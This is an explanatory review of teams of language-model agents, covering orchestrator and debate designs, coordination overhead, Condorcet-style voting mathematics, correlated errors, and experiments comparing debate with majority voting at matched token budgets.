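# Teams of language-model agents: coordination costs, conflicting outputs and cross-checking

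## What multi-agent systems are and what is claimed for them

A language model is a program that reads text and writes more of it. In a multi-agent system, several copies of such a program divide a task, send each other messages, and often check one another's results before the user sees anything. Developers use these systems for work such as writing software, searching the web and analysing companies. The design borrows from human organisations, and so does the usual claim for it, that a team whose members specialise and check each other's work gets more right than one worker does. Kim and Liu (2026), in *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, a Google Research post, describe the rule of thumb that developers have drawn from this as "more agents are better". This rule combines several claims, some of which could be true while others are false.

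### Agents, contexts and what counts as one

An agent is a language model running in a loop. It reasons about the task, acts (often by calling a tool such as a web search or a code interpreter), reads the result and goes round again. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, the research behind that post, write the loop out formally. An agent has a model, a set of tool calls it may make, a memory, and a rule that picks the next action from the history so far. The history starts as the task description. At each step the model picks an action, the environment returns an observation, and the software appends the pair:

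new history = old history + (action, observation)

A model's context is the text it can read when it produces its next output. When the history grows too long to fit, the software shortens it. Developers measure context in tokens, units of text about the size of a word or part of one, and usually measure the cost of a run in tokens too.

A single-agent system has one such loop and one context, however many tools it uses. A multi-agent system has two or more agents with separate contexts, and it combines their outputs or passes them from one agent to another. The agents often run the same model with different instructions. Because their contexts are separate, one agent gets information that another has read only through a message.

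This is why an agent that drafts an answer, criticises the draft and rewrites it still counts as one agent, even after ten rounds. Kim and colleagues describe the criticism as staying inside a single decision-making loop. The critic sees everything the writer saw, including whatever reasoning led to the mistake, without needing a message to pass it on. If a second copy of the same model reviews the draft with a fresh context, there are two agents. The distinction matters when comparing designs, because if a team may revise its answer and the single agent it competes with may not, the result can't show whether teamwork or revision helped.

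### Five arrangements

Kim and colleagues compare five ways of using agents. Their paper includes traces, which are records of what agents did in a run, for a task similar to writing a short report on a planned merger. Such a report would cover what regulators are likely to do, what can be learned from the companies' filings, and how the deal would affect operations.

A single agent works through a task one step at a time. In the trace, it searches for merger news and gets superficial results, skims the filings, and spends turns three to seven going through sources one by one without covering enough material. Its advantage is that everything it has read is in one context. If a news story gives a spring closing date and a filing gives an autumn one, the agent has both dates available when it writes.

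In the independent arrangement, three agents work at the same time without communicating, and a final step merges their outputs. In Kim and colleagues' version, this step joins the outputs end to end without comparing them or taking a vote, so the merger report would contain both closing dates. A bad result for this arrangement is therefore not evidence against majority voting, which takes the most common of several independent answers.

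The centralised arrangement adds an orchestrator, an agent that splits up the task, assigns the parts and combines the results. In the trace, one worker covers news and regulation, another the filings, and a third the operational impact. Workers communicate only with the orchestrator. It can notice the two dates and ask a worker to check again, but it has only the workers' accounts of the documents.

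In the decentralised arrangement, no agent is in charge. Each agent drafts its own answer, reads the others' drafts, and revises over several rounds, a procedure researchers call debate. The agents notice the conflicting dates quickly because each of them reads both, but they may not settle on the right one.

A hybrid system keeps the orchestrator but also lets workers exchange some messages directly. For example, the agent reading the filings could send news of a planned plant closure straight to the agent studying operations.

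| Arrangement | Who sends messages to whom | Set-up in Kim and colleagues | Model calls grow with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single | No one | 1 agent, up to 10 steps | k |
| Independent | Each agent to the merging step | 3 agents | nk + 1 |
| Centralised | Orchestrator and each worker | 1 orchestrator, 3 workers, up to 5 rounds | rnk + r |
| Decentralised | Every agent and every other | 3 agents, 3 rounds | dnk + 1 |
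| Hybrid | Orchestrator and workers, plus some workers with each other | As centralised, plus limited peer exchange | rnk + r + p |

Here k is the number of steps an agent may take, n the number of agents, r the orchestrator's rounds, d the debate rounds and p the rounds of direct exchange between workers. The formulas give the rate of growth, not an exact count. The amount of computation grows quickly because the number of rounds is multiplied by the number of agents and the number of steps.

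### The claimed benefits

Sources differ on the advantages of multi-agent systems. *ORCH*, a paper on a system that merges several agents' analyses of multiple-choice questions, lists division of labour, parallel processing, robustness through redundancy, and the freedom to add agents as a task grows. *Building multi-agent systems*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, names three situations in which several agents have consistently outperformed one: when clutter in the context degrades performance, when tasks can run in parallel, and when specialisation improves focus or the choice of tools. Together, the two lists contain four claims that experiments could test.

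Parallel work is the simplest claimed benefit. Three agents searching at once can finish sooner than one, or cover more in the same time, provided that the parts of the task don't depend on each other. The merger report divides well, but extra agents would be mostly idle in a plan where each step needs the outcome of the last. This benefit can be tested by comparing the team's time and coverage with those of one agent doing the same parts in sequence.

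Specialisation means giving agents different instructions and tools. When one model plays every role, the "lawyer" and the "accountant" have the same training, so a role can only change which parts of the model's knowledge and habits the agent draws on. One could test whether specialisation helps by running the same team without the roles.

Dividing work among agents is said to give each one a cleaner context, because it doesn't have to read what the others read. The agent working on operations, for example, never processes the forty news stories that another agent went through. The software developer Simon Willison, commenting in 2025 on Anthropic's account of its own research system, thought this was the main benefit, as a way of managing a limit of 200,000 tokens. If he is right, the benefit should shrink as models get better at handling long contexts, and it should be smallest on short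 tasks.

The claim that multi-agent systems are more reliable rests mostly on cross-verification, in which one agent checks another's output before the system accepts it. Hong, Zhuge and colleagues (2023) say in *MetaGPT* that agents with domain expertise can verify intermediate results and so reduce errors. The hope is that the checker will catch what the first agent missed, which depends on the two making different mistakes. The more correlated their errors are, meaning that the agents tend to get the same questions wrong, the less their agreement proves. A test of cross-verification should count both the errors a checker catches and the correct answers it spoils.

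### The costs

Coordination overhead is the extra resources a team uses compared with one agent on the same task. Kim and colleagues measure it as the number of extra turns the team takes, divided by the number the single agent takes. A team that takes 20 turns where one agent takes 8 has an overhead of 150%. Their averages range from 58% for independent agents to 515% for the hybrid. According to Anthropic figures quoted by Willison, agents use about 4 times the tokens of an ordinary chat and multi-agent systems about 15 times, so a team costs roughly four times as much as a single agent, if the tasks are comparable.

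Agents also lose information when they compress what they know into messages, which Kim and colleagues call a coordination tax. The agent on the filings may read two hundred pages and send back a paragraph. If the paragraph omits a clause that lets either company walk away, the orchestrator has no way to notice the omission. Hong and colleagues compare the problem to the children's game of telephone. To reduce the loss, they had agents write structured documents into a shared pool, where each agent takes the ones relevant to its role. Some loss may be useful. Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, found that agents did better when they read a summary of the others' answers than when they read the answers in full.

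Agents with different contexts can reach conflicting conclusions, and the team then needs a way to choose between them. A single agent can contradict itself too, but Kim and colleagues also count coordination failures, which occur only in teams: agents misread messages, clash over who does what, or work from different versions of the facts.

Agents can also get stuck in endless loops. *ChatDev* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports that in a plain exchange, two agents can swap roles, repeat instructions and send empty replies. Designers therefore set limits. ChatDev closes a subtask after two revisions that leave the code unchanged, or after ten rounds, and MetaGPT allows three attempts at fixing a program. These limits cap the cost but do not improve the work. Agreement between agents is also an unreliable reason to stop, because debates in the experiments by Du and colleagues usually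 converged, but sometimes on a wrong answer that every agent confidently affirmed.

### Where the claims came from

All three of these systems date from 2023, and they ran on OpenAI models that are now several generations old.

The debate paper came first, in May. Du and colleagues gave each question to three copies of the model behind ChatGPT, showed every copy the others' answers, and asked for an updated one. They compared two rounds of this with a single answer, with one agent reflecting on its own answer, and, on the reasoning tasks, with a majority vote. The figures are percentages correct:

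| Method | Arithmetic | School mathematics | Biographies | MMLU exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 67.0 | 77.0 | 66.0 | 63.9 |
| One agent, reflecting | 72.1 | 75.0 | 68.3 | 57.7 |
| Majority vote | 69.0 | 81.0 | not run | not run |
| Debate | 81.8 | 85.0 | 73.8 | 71.1 |

Debate scores highest in every column. The authors also found cases in which all the agents began with wrong answers and reached the right one through debate, which a vote could never do. It is less clear how much the table proves. The mathematics test used one hundred problems, and debate beat voting by four, with error margins of 3.5 and 3.9 points on the two scores. Three agents debating over two rounds also write at least six answers, while the vote had three. The authors left voting out of the factual tests because they said the responses were hard to compare, which is true of biographies but puzzling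 for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Only the arithmetic result, almost 13 points above the vote, is hard to dismiss as noise, though the extra answers could still account for some of it.

ChatDev, which followed in July, simulates a software company. Agents in roles such as chief executive, programmer, reviewer and tester talk in pairs through the design, coding and testing phases, and each phase passes only its finished solution to the next. Qian and colleagues scored the programs on quality, the product of three measures: the share with no placeholder code left in, the share that ran, and how closely the code matched the request. ChatDev scored 0.395, against 0.142 for GPT-Engineer, a single agent that works in one step with no chance to revise. Most of the difference came from the share of programs that ran, which was 88% for ChatDev and 36% for GPT-Engineer. ChatDev also used about three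 times the tokens and more than nine times the time, so the comparison doesn't show how well one agent would have done with the same tokens and time.

The same paper tests specialisation. When the authors deleted the role descriptions but kept the conversations, quality fell to 0.221, so roles evidently mattered. But one explanation they give is that a programmer agent told to prefer graphical interfaces builds them, and a single agent could follow that instruction too.

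MetaGPT, from August, runs its software company as an assembly line of product manager, architect, project manager, engineer and tester, who pass along documents instead of chatting. Hong and colleagues reported that it solved 85.9% of the problems in HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming tasks, and 87.7% of those in a similar set called MBPP, ahead of single models including GPT-4. On two larger tasks, the engineer alone cost $0.92 and produced code that did not work. Adding three other roles raised the cost to $1.39 and produced a perfect score. Two tasks are very few, and each added role also added a planning step, so the gain may come from the planning.

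Early versions of MetaGPT missed errors in review, so the developers had the engineer agent write tests, run its own code and fix what failed. This raised the two benchmark scores by 4.2 and 5.4 points. The improvement comes from running the program rather than from agents checking each other's work, and any single agent with a code interpreter can do that.

The MetaGPT and ChatDev teams also tested each other's systems, with opposite results. On seven tasks, Hong and colleagues rated MetaGPT's code 3.75 out of 4 for running properly and ChatDev's 2.25. Qian and colleagues found that 88% of ChatDev's programs ran, compared with 41% of MetaGPT's. Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 7*, attributes the difference to different benchmarks and measures, and points out that a HumanEval score does not measure the tokens used or turns wasted in getting it.

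### Better than what, and at what cost

A claim that several agents do better should specify what they are compared with. A single quick answer is easy to beat. An agent that is allowed to revise its work is harder to beat, and so is a vote among independent answers. The comparison is hardest to dismiss when both sides get the same budget of tokens or some other resource. Sometimes a single agent only needs a better prompt. Anthropic reports seeing development teams spend months on elaborate multi-agent designs, then get equivalent results by improving one agent's prompt.

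The cost also needs a unit, since tokens, money and waiting time don't always rise and fall together. In Hong and colleagues' own comparison, MetaGPT used 62% more tokens than ChatDev but finished in 541 seconds rather than 762. The extra tokens could be worthwhile for someone waiting on the merger report, but probably not for someone ordering ten thousand such reports overnight.

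## What mathematics says about voting, messages and debate

Researchers can compare a team with a single agent partly by calculation, without an experiment. If they assume how often each agent is right, how much the agents' mistakes overlap and how the agents react to each other's answers, they can calculate the team's accuracy and token use. The calculations are short, but the assumptions need more attention because they affect the conclusion. Researchers have proved both that debate brings no gain on average and that it can beat a vote, and the two proofs are compatible because they rest on different assumptions.

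### Voting

Suppose that five agents answer a yes-or-no question, that each is right 70% of the time, and that their errors are independent, so one agent's mistake makes another's no more likely. The majority is right when at least three agents are. Three right answers can fall among five agents in ten ways, four in five ways, and five in one way:

three right: 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² = 0.309

four right: 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 = 0.360

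five right: 0.7⁵ = 0.168

These add up to 0.837, so the vote is right about 84% of the time although no agent does better than 70%. The same sum for agents that are right 40% of the time gives 32%, because voting amplifies the agents' tendency to be right or wrong.

The Marquis de Condorcet published the general result, now known as the jury theorem, in 1785. The modern version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* assumes that every voter has the same chance of being right, that this chance exceeds one half, and that voters are right or wrong independently of one another. Under these assumptions, the majority's chance of being right rises as the (odd) number of voters grows, and approaches 100%.

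Independence is the hard assumption to satisfy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that agents can fail to be independent even if they never communicate. Voters who have never met still share evidence, concepts and methods, and if a piece of that evidence is misleading, it misleads all of them. Five copies of one language model share their training and usually their prompt.

A crude way to represent this is to let all five agents repeat a single draw in 60% of cases and answer independently in the other 40%. When they repeat one draw, the vote is worth exactly one agent:

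0.6 × 0.70 + 0.4 × 0.837 = 0.755

Each agent is still right 70% of the time, but the vote now adds about 5 points instead of 14. More agents don't repair this, and agreement between them proves much less:

| | Independent errors | One shared draw in 60% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of five is right | 84% | 75% |
| Majority of a very large group is right | approaches 100% | approaches 82% |
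| A unanimous vote of five is right | 98.6% | 73% |

In the right-hand column, therefore, no number of copies does as well as five independent agents. The last row matters most to someone reading the output, because a five-to-nil vote looks almost certain to be right but here is barely more reliable than a single answer.

*Odds Law* (2026), a theoretical paper on how groups of problem-solvers become reliable, has a general version of this ceiling. However large the committee, its error rate settles at the probability that the shared cause pulls the typical voter below one half. If shared causes only add noise and never pull voters that low, the vote still converges on the truth, just more slowly. The paper also converts correlation into an effective number of voters:

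effective voters = n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)

In the copying example the correlation is 0.6, so five agents are equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. At a correlation of 0.1, a thousand agents are equivalent to about ten. The formula matches the spread of the vote share but does not directly give the committee's accuracy, so it is most useful as a warning about large teams. The correlation can be high in practice. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time.

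According to the encyclopedia entry, holding the shared causes fixed rarely makes the theorem apply. Agents facing the same misleading document may still err independently given that document, but they are probably no longer right more than half the time, which the theorem also requires. The entry recommends keeping the conclusion that larger groups tend to be more reliable and dropping the one that huge groups are infallible.

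Similarly, a model's average benchmark score doesn't determine how much voting will help. A model that scores 70% might have a 70% chance of being right on every question, in which case a majority vote over five runs raises the score to 84%. If its chance is 90% on half the questions and 50% on the other half, the vote raises the score to 75%. If it always gets the same 70% of the questions right and the rest wrong, voting changes nothing. Working out the value of a vote therefore requires running the model several times on each question.

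The margin of a vote also carries information. For independent voters on a two-way question, *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives the chance that the majority is right after the votes are in, where p is each voter's accuracy and d the number of votes by which the majority leads:

chance = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^d)

If each agent is independently right with probability p = 0.7, a vote of fourteen agents is right 93.8% of the time overall. After an 8–6 split, however, the majority is right only 84.5% of the time, the same as after a 2–0 vote. A 3–2 majority is right 70% of the time, the same as a single agent.

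With more than two options, a vote can find the right answer even if each agent gives it less than half the time. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) prove in *Debate or Vote* that a large enough vote finds the right answer as long as each agent gives it more often than any single wrong one. The guarantee applies only when the number of agents exceeds the number of options divided by the square of the right answer's lead over the most common wrong one. With four options and a lead of ten percentage points, that means more than 400 agents, so the guarantee would not cover a team of five. The paper also has a sharper bound for small groups.

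### Messages

Agents that vote share only their answers. In most teams, agents also share findings, and some information is lost when they do. Tran and Kiela (2026) use the data processing inequality, a standard theorem, to argue in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* that this loss puts teams at a disadvantage.

Let Y be the correct answer, C the full context that a single agent would have, and M the messages that a team's agents make out of that context. The mutual information I(Y;C) measures, in bits, how much knowing C reduces uncertainty about Y. It is zero when C is irrelevant, and one bit when C settles a question that was otherwise a coin toss. Because M comes from C alone, possibly with some randomness in the writing,

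I(Y;C) ≥ I(Y;M)

Tran and Kiela then use this to compare error rates. A single agent that has C could write the team's messages itself and answer from them alone, exactly as the team would. It can therefore match any error rate the team achieves, so its best possible error rate can't be higher than the team's.

The theorem assumes the best possible use of the context, but language models lose track of details in long contexts. Tran and Kiela represent this by replacing C with a degraded version, in which some passages are missing or obscured by distractors. The theorem ranks the full context above both the degraded context and the messages, but it doesn't establish which of those two is better. For example, a single agent reading forty news stories may overlook a clause about a break-up fee in the twenty-third, while a worker that reads only four stories may report it. Tran and Kiela therefore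 predict that single agents lead when they use their context well and that the lead shrinks as they use it worse. In their experiments with equal reasoning budgets, single agents mostly did better.

The inequality also stops applying when agents gather their own facts. If a worker runs a search and opens a filing the single agent never saw, its message does not come from C. The inequality would hold again if C were redefined as everything that any agent on the team has read, but the comparison would then be with a single agent that has done all the searching and fitted the results into one context. Whether such an agent exists at the same price and speed is a practical question.

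In *PACE*, a framework for comparing teams and single agents on equal resources, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) proves a related result about evidence. Suppose every agent sees some shared evidence and each may also hold private evidence. If all the private evidence combined adds nothing about the answer beyond what the shared evidence contains, then the transcript of a discussion adds nothing either, however many rounds it lasts, because every message is a product of the evidence, earlier messages and chance. For example, if five copies of a model have the same prompt, discussion among them cannot supply a fact that is missing from it.

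Discussion can still help agents with the same prompt. The question of whether 1,000,009 is prime contains all the information an agent needs to answer it. Another agent's message that the number equals 293 × 3,413 adds no information in the mathematical sense, but it saves a great deal of work and is easy to check. The theorem assumes an ideal reader who can work things out without effort. As Sajjadi Mohammadabadi points out, real models do better with more computation on the same evidence, and discussion is one way to use more computation. The theorem therefore does not establish whether debate or voting works better for the same amount of computation.

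Some private evidence is useful only when agents combine it. In the *PACE* example, three agents each hold one bit, a 0 or a 1 from a fair coin toss, and the answer is 1 if the number of ones is odd and 0 otherwise. Given only one or two of the bits, the answer is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, but all three bits determine it. An orchestrator that dropped every message that was uninformative by itself would drop all three and be unable to work out the answer.

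For this kind of gain, agents must hold useful private evidence and mention it, and the reader must combine it correctly. *PACE* includes a simple model of whether the evidence gets mentioned. If the answer needs S private facts and agents mention each with probability q, independently of the others, they mention all of them with probability q^S. With ten facts and a 90% chance of mentioning each, agents mention all ten only about 35% of the time.

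### Debate

Choi and colleagues model debate with belief counts, which work like an urn of coloured balls. Each agent has an urn with one colour for each possible answer. To give an answer it draws a ball, so an urn with seven balls for the right answer and three for wrong ones produces the right answer 70% of the time. (Formally, the agent first draws a set of probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution and then an answer from those probabilities, which comes to the same thing for a single answer.) After each round the agent adds one ball for every answer it has read, including its own:

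new count for an answer = old count + number of agents that gave it

If five such agents each start with seven right balls out of ten, an average of 3.5 of their five answers in a round are right, so the expected share of right balls afterwards is (7 + 3.5) / 15, which is again 0.7. The actual share changes, rising to 12 out of 15, or 80%, if all five answers are right and falling to 60% if only two are. But the rises and falls cancel on average, and the same is true in the next round, starting from the new share.

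Choi and colleagues prove that an agent's belief in the right answer is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value equals its present value, whenever the average belief of the agents it reads, itself included, equals its own. Identical agents that all read each other meet this condition. In this model, debate does not change an agent's expected accuracy. Choi and colleagues conclude that the vote does "essentially all the work", which fits their experiments on seven benchmarks.

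The theorem concerns the accuracy of individual agents, but a team's final answer usually comes from a vote after the last round, when the agents have read each other's work and become more alike. *PACE* analyses an extreme case in which each agent in each round either keeps its answer or, with a fixed probability, copies that of a random colleague. Average accuracy stays the same while the correlation between agents rises towards 1. With five agents that copy half the time, the votes are equivalent to about 3.0 independent ones after one round of copying and 2.2 after two. Eventually all five agree, and their shared answer is right exactly as often as a single first draft. With the numbers used earlier, the team would be right 84% of the time if it voted at once, but only 70% of the time once all five agree.

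An obvious objection to the urn model is that it counts each answer as one ball, regardless of the reasoning behind it. A correct derivation therefore has the same influence as a flawed one. Anyone who hopes debate will help presumably expects agents to be able to tell the two apart, which the model rules out by assumption.

In that sense the theorem identifies what debate needs in order to work, more than it shows that debate fails.

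Other papers analyse debate without that assumption. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) discusses the martingale theorem alongside one by Hu and colleagues, in which agents treat each other's answers as evidence about a hidden concept behind the question. Under certain regularity conditions, that debate can beat the initial vote. In *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026), each agent adds a private critique to the counts, and expected belief in the right answer rises if the critiques favour that answer. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) gets a similar rise by weighting answers by the agents' stated confidence, provided that confidence correlates with correctness. In that paper's analysis, more varied first answers also help, because they raise the chance of success at the start, but they don't change how debate affects that chance.

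All of these depend on the agents having some ability to recognise a right answer, and that ability varies between models. *When Debate Helps* (2026) ran two small models through the same procedure, and one gained little over voting while the other gained persistently. Choi and colleagues tested an ideal that is impossible in practice, in which an agent that reaches the right answer never changes it, and two practical substitutes that treat the majority's answer as the right one. The substitutes improved on ordinary debate, but they would entrench an error that most of the agents shared.

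*PACE* has a simpler model that leaves the reasons for changes of mind aside and only tracks how often they happen. In each round, a wrong agent becomes right with probability τ(wrong→right), and a right agent becomes wrong with probability τ(right→wrong). Accuracy then moves towards a threshold:

p* = τ(wrong→right) / [τ(wrong→right) + τ(right→wrong)]

Suppose that in each round 30% of wrong agents correct themselves and 10% of right agents abandon a correct answer. Debate then raises accuracy if it starts below 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1) = 75% and lowers it if it starts above. Agents that start at 60% accuracy go to 66% after one round and about 70% after two. Agents that start at 90% fall to 84% and then about 80%. Wrong agents are three times as likely as right ones to switch, but the stronger group has few wrong answers to correct and many right ones to lose. A debate that helps a weak model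 can therefore harm a strong one, even if both react to criticism in the same way.

If a checker filters the changes, letting through 90% of those to a right answer and 20% of those to a wrong one, the two rates become 0.27 and 0.02, and the threshold rises from 75% to 93%. For a fair comparison, the single agent should have the same checker.

The threshold assumes that agents change their answers at constant rates, but a real agent is probably more likely to give way when four colleagues disagree with it than when one does. If agents give way in proportion to the share of colleagues against them, equally strongly in both directions, the drift disappears and debate is again the fair game described by Choi and colleagues. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also shows that a threshold estimated from a debate's transcript lies above the starting accuracy exactly when accuracy rose in that debate, so it can't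 explain the rise. Agents that ignored each other and answered again would also change their answers in both directions, so evidence of persuasion requires a comparison with agents that answer twice without reading anything in between.

### The price of a debate in single answers

A debate should at least beat the vote that its tokens could have paid for. *PACE* gives a formula for the size of that vote. Let K be the number of agents and T the number of rounds, counting the first, in which the agents answer alone. Every agent reads the prompt and writes an answer in every round, which costs as much as KT single answers. From the second round on, each agent also reads the latest answers of its K − 1 colleagues. If r is the share of a single answer's tokens that the model writes, as opposed to the prompt it reads, the total is

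k = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

If the prompt has 200 tokens and each answer has 800, r is 0.8. With five agents and two rounds, the ten answers use 10,000 tokens, including prompts, and the 20 messages that agents read between rounds use another 16,000. The total of 26,000 tokens is enough for 26 single answers. A third round raises that to the equivalent of 47. If agents reread the full history each time, including their own messages, two rounds use as many tokens as 30 single answers and three use as many as 75, because the reading then grows with the square of the number of rounds. Du and colleagues' debate experiment had three agents and two rounds. A version that passed on full answers would use as many tokens as 6 to 12 single answers, compared with 3 for the vote.

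A vote among 26 independent answers, each right 70% of the time, is right 98% of the time, which would be very hard for any debate to beat. But if in 60% of cases all the answers repeat a single draw, the vote is right only 81% of the time, compared with 75% for a vote among five answers with the same correlation. How hard the vote is to beat therefore depends heavily on the correlation between answers, which also affects the debate.

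Sajjadi Mohammadabadi combines cost and correlation in one condition, using a normal approximation for questions with two possible answers and assuming that the single answers are independent. In the debate above, discussion would have to raise each agent's accuracy from 70% to about 85% to match the vote, even if the final answers were still independent, and to about 93% if their correlation were 0.5.

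The formula counts all tokens equally, but providers usually charge more for tokens a model writes than for tokens it reads, and much of a debate is reading. If written tokens cost five times as much, the 26,000-token debate costs about as much as 14 single answers. A designer should therefore compare the debate with 14 single answers if money is the limit, or with 26 if total tokens are.

### Errors over long tasks

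The questions so far have each had one answer, but some tasks have many steps that must all be right. On these tasks, even small error rates compound. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 100 steps without an error with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. For 1,000 steps, the probability is about 0.00004.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, deal with this by voting at every step. Their system, MAKER, gives each step to fresh agents that see only what the step requires. It keeps asking for answers until one leads every other by k votes, then accepts that answer and moves on. In the simplest case, with one right answer and one wrong rival, the chance of accepting the right one is

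chance = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)

This is the earlier formula for a vote with a known margin, except that the system now chooses the margin in advance and keeps voting until it gets it. With p at 0.99, each extra vote of margin makes an error about 99 times rarer:

| Required lead k | Errors per step | 100 steps without error | 1,048,575 steps without error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 37% | practically 0% |
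| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | 99% | practically 0% |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 99.99% | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | over 99.99% | 99% |

Reaching a lead of four takes about four answers per step on average, because the agents nearly always agree. The lead needed for a given chance of success grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the total number of answers grows only slightly faster than the number of steps.

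The agents have to vote often. If each agent handled 1,000 steps before a vote, error-free blocks would be so rare that, by the formula of Meyerson and colleagues, the whole task would cost about 23,000 times as much at this error rate. This is a mathematical argument for dividing a task into small steps. It doesn't depend on specialised roles, so it applies equally to one model that answers each step several times in separate contexts.

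The last column of the table is the number of moves in the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, in which a player moves a stack from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. MAKER made all 1,048,575 moves without an error, using GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, and a lead of three. A lead of three was enough because the model's error rate was lower than in the table.

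Correlated errors threaten this scheme more than they threaten an ordinary vote. If the model gives a particular wrong answer to a step more often than the right one, extra votes only make failure more certain, and one such step in a million ruins the run. In a trial that ran the model twice on 10,000 randomly chosen steps, it got none wrong both times. In the full run, some steps produced repeated errors, and one took 18 rounds of voting. Meyerson and colleagues reduced the problem by discarding answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, on the theory that both are signs of reasoning that went wrong early.

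The puzzle also suits the method unusually well, because the prompt supplied the winning strategy, every step had one correct move, and the agents' answers were easy to compare. For many other tasks, 0.99¹⁰⁰ underestimates the chance of success because it treats each error as final. A programming agent that runs its code can find and fix some of its mistakes. If it fixes nine out of ten before they matter, its chance of finishing 100 steps without an uncorrected error rises from 37% to about 90%, even without voting.

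### What these models leave out

Nearly all of the voting results require answers that a program can match and count. Three reports on the same merger, for example, will never match word for word, so a program can't find a majority among them. For work like this, *PACE* suggests comparing a team against a baseline of several independent drafts and one more model call that reads them all and selects or combines them. That last call can also err, and the jury theorem does not cover it.

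These mathematical models mostly treat all errors as equally bad. An agent reviewing code may do more harm by approving a dangerous change than by rejecting a sound one, in which case a bare majority may be the wrong rule for approval. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) shows that the best voting threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does and on how the errors correlate. Its model was fitted to votes from 28 language models on four tasks, then used to predict losses and set thresholds for new cases.

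The token formula leaves out waiting time. Twenty-six independent answers can be generated at once, in roughly the time the slowest one takes, but the second round of a debate can't start until the first has ended. One agent that spent the same number of tokens on a single long chain of reasoning could take longer than either. Someone who needs the merger report within ten minutes may reasonably pay for tokens that count as waste under the formula.

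The formulas also don't describe how to divide a task. In the voting and debate models, all the agents work on the same question, and Meyerson and colleagues take the list of steps as given. An orchestrator has to decide for itself how to split up a merger report, for example into news, filings and operations. If it assigns no worker to the companies' debts, the report will be wrong even if each worker does its own part correctly.

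## Experiments on questions with known answers: debate, voting and longer thinking

When questions have known answers, researchers can count how often a team is right, but choosing what to compare the team with is harder. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, 1,017 mathematics word problems with unusually large numbers. A single quick answer was right 25.6% of the time. Ten copies of the model that debated over three rounds and then voted were right 58.8% of the time. Ten copies that spent the three rounds revising their own answers, without seeing the others', and then voted did slightly better, at 61.0%. Answering repeatedly and voting was therefore enough to produce the whole 33-point improvement over a single answer, without any debate.

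Matching the budgets of both sides guards against this mistake, though the amounts don't have to be exactly equal. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi points out that a gain from debating can be ruled out if a simpler method does at least as well while using no more of the resource. Researchers can credit the debate with a gain only if it beats a method that used at least as much. Beating a single quick answer proves little, because a single quick answer always uses less than a debate.

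### Which resource to match

A comparison can match any of six resources, and each leaves something out if it is the only one matched:

| Resource | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning tokens | Text a model writes while thinking | Prompts and messages that agents read |
| Total tokens | Everything agents read and write | Price differences, waiting time |
| Money | The provider's bill | Waiting time |
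| Time | The wait from question to answer | How many agents work at once |
| Samples | Independent answers | The length of each answer |
| Tool calls | Searches, program runs, tests | Thinking between calls |

Whether debate uses more tokens than solo revision can depend on whether the count includes tokens read or only tokens written. When Bertalanič and Fortuna had their ten Qwen agents debate hard exam questions, the agents wrote 2,312 tokens per question, compared with 2,779 when they revised alone. But they read 15,089 tokens, compared with 3,391 alone, so debate used almost three times as many tokens in total. Accuracy comparisons can also mislead if one setup makes more tool calls than the other, because a higher score may come from the tool rather than the teamwork.

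### Debate or a vote

Choi and colleagues had five copies of a model answer each question alone, debate for two, three or five rounds, and then vote. They compared the result with a vote on the copies' first answers. Debate starts from those same answers, so it always uses more computation than voting on them directly, and it can't have lost for lack of computation.

They ran this on seven benchmarks with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. Two cover arithmetic and school mathematics. The other five cover professional medicine, formal logic, common sense, the most likely continuation of an everyday scene, and which of two chatbot replies people preferred. The last row below is Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's average over the 14 pairs of model and benchmark, and the rows above it break down the same results by subject. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

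| | Single answer | Debate, two rounds | Vote without debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic and school mathematics (4 pairs) | 78.9 | 81.5 | 92.3 |
| The other five benchmarks (10 pairs) | 62.3 | 67.5 | 67.6 |
| All 14 pairs | 67.0 | 71.5 | 74.7 |

Voting's lead over debate comes almost entirely from the mathematics. On the other benchmarks, debate and voting tie on average, though debate uses more computation. In arithmetic, the Qwen agents' first vote was right on 99% of the problems, but after two rounds of debate their vote was right on 76%, so debate overturned many correct majorities. This result is striking because Du and colleagues had found debate's clearest advantage in arithmetic in 2023.

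Letting each agent see only some of the others' answers made little difference, and this setup averaged 71.6% across the 14 pairs. Having a central agent read all the answers and write the update was much worse, averaging 63.2%, which was below the average for a single answer.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gave voting a token budget closer to debate's in an experiment on 250 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam set. Five copies of Llama 3.1 8B debating over three rounds scored 56.7% and used 19,571 tokens per question. A vote among sixteen independent answers scored 58.1% and used 13,982. The uncertainty on the difference runs from 6.5 points in favour of voting to 3.5 in favour of debate, so the experiment rules out a large advantage for debate but not a small one. Taking a vote on the debaters' first answers would have used 78% fewer tokens and scored 0.8 points lower, a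 difference well within the noise.

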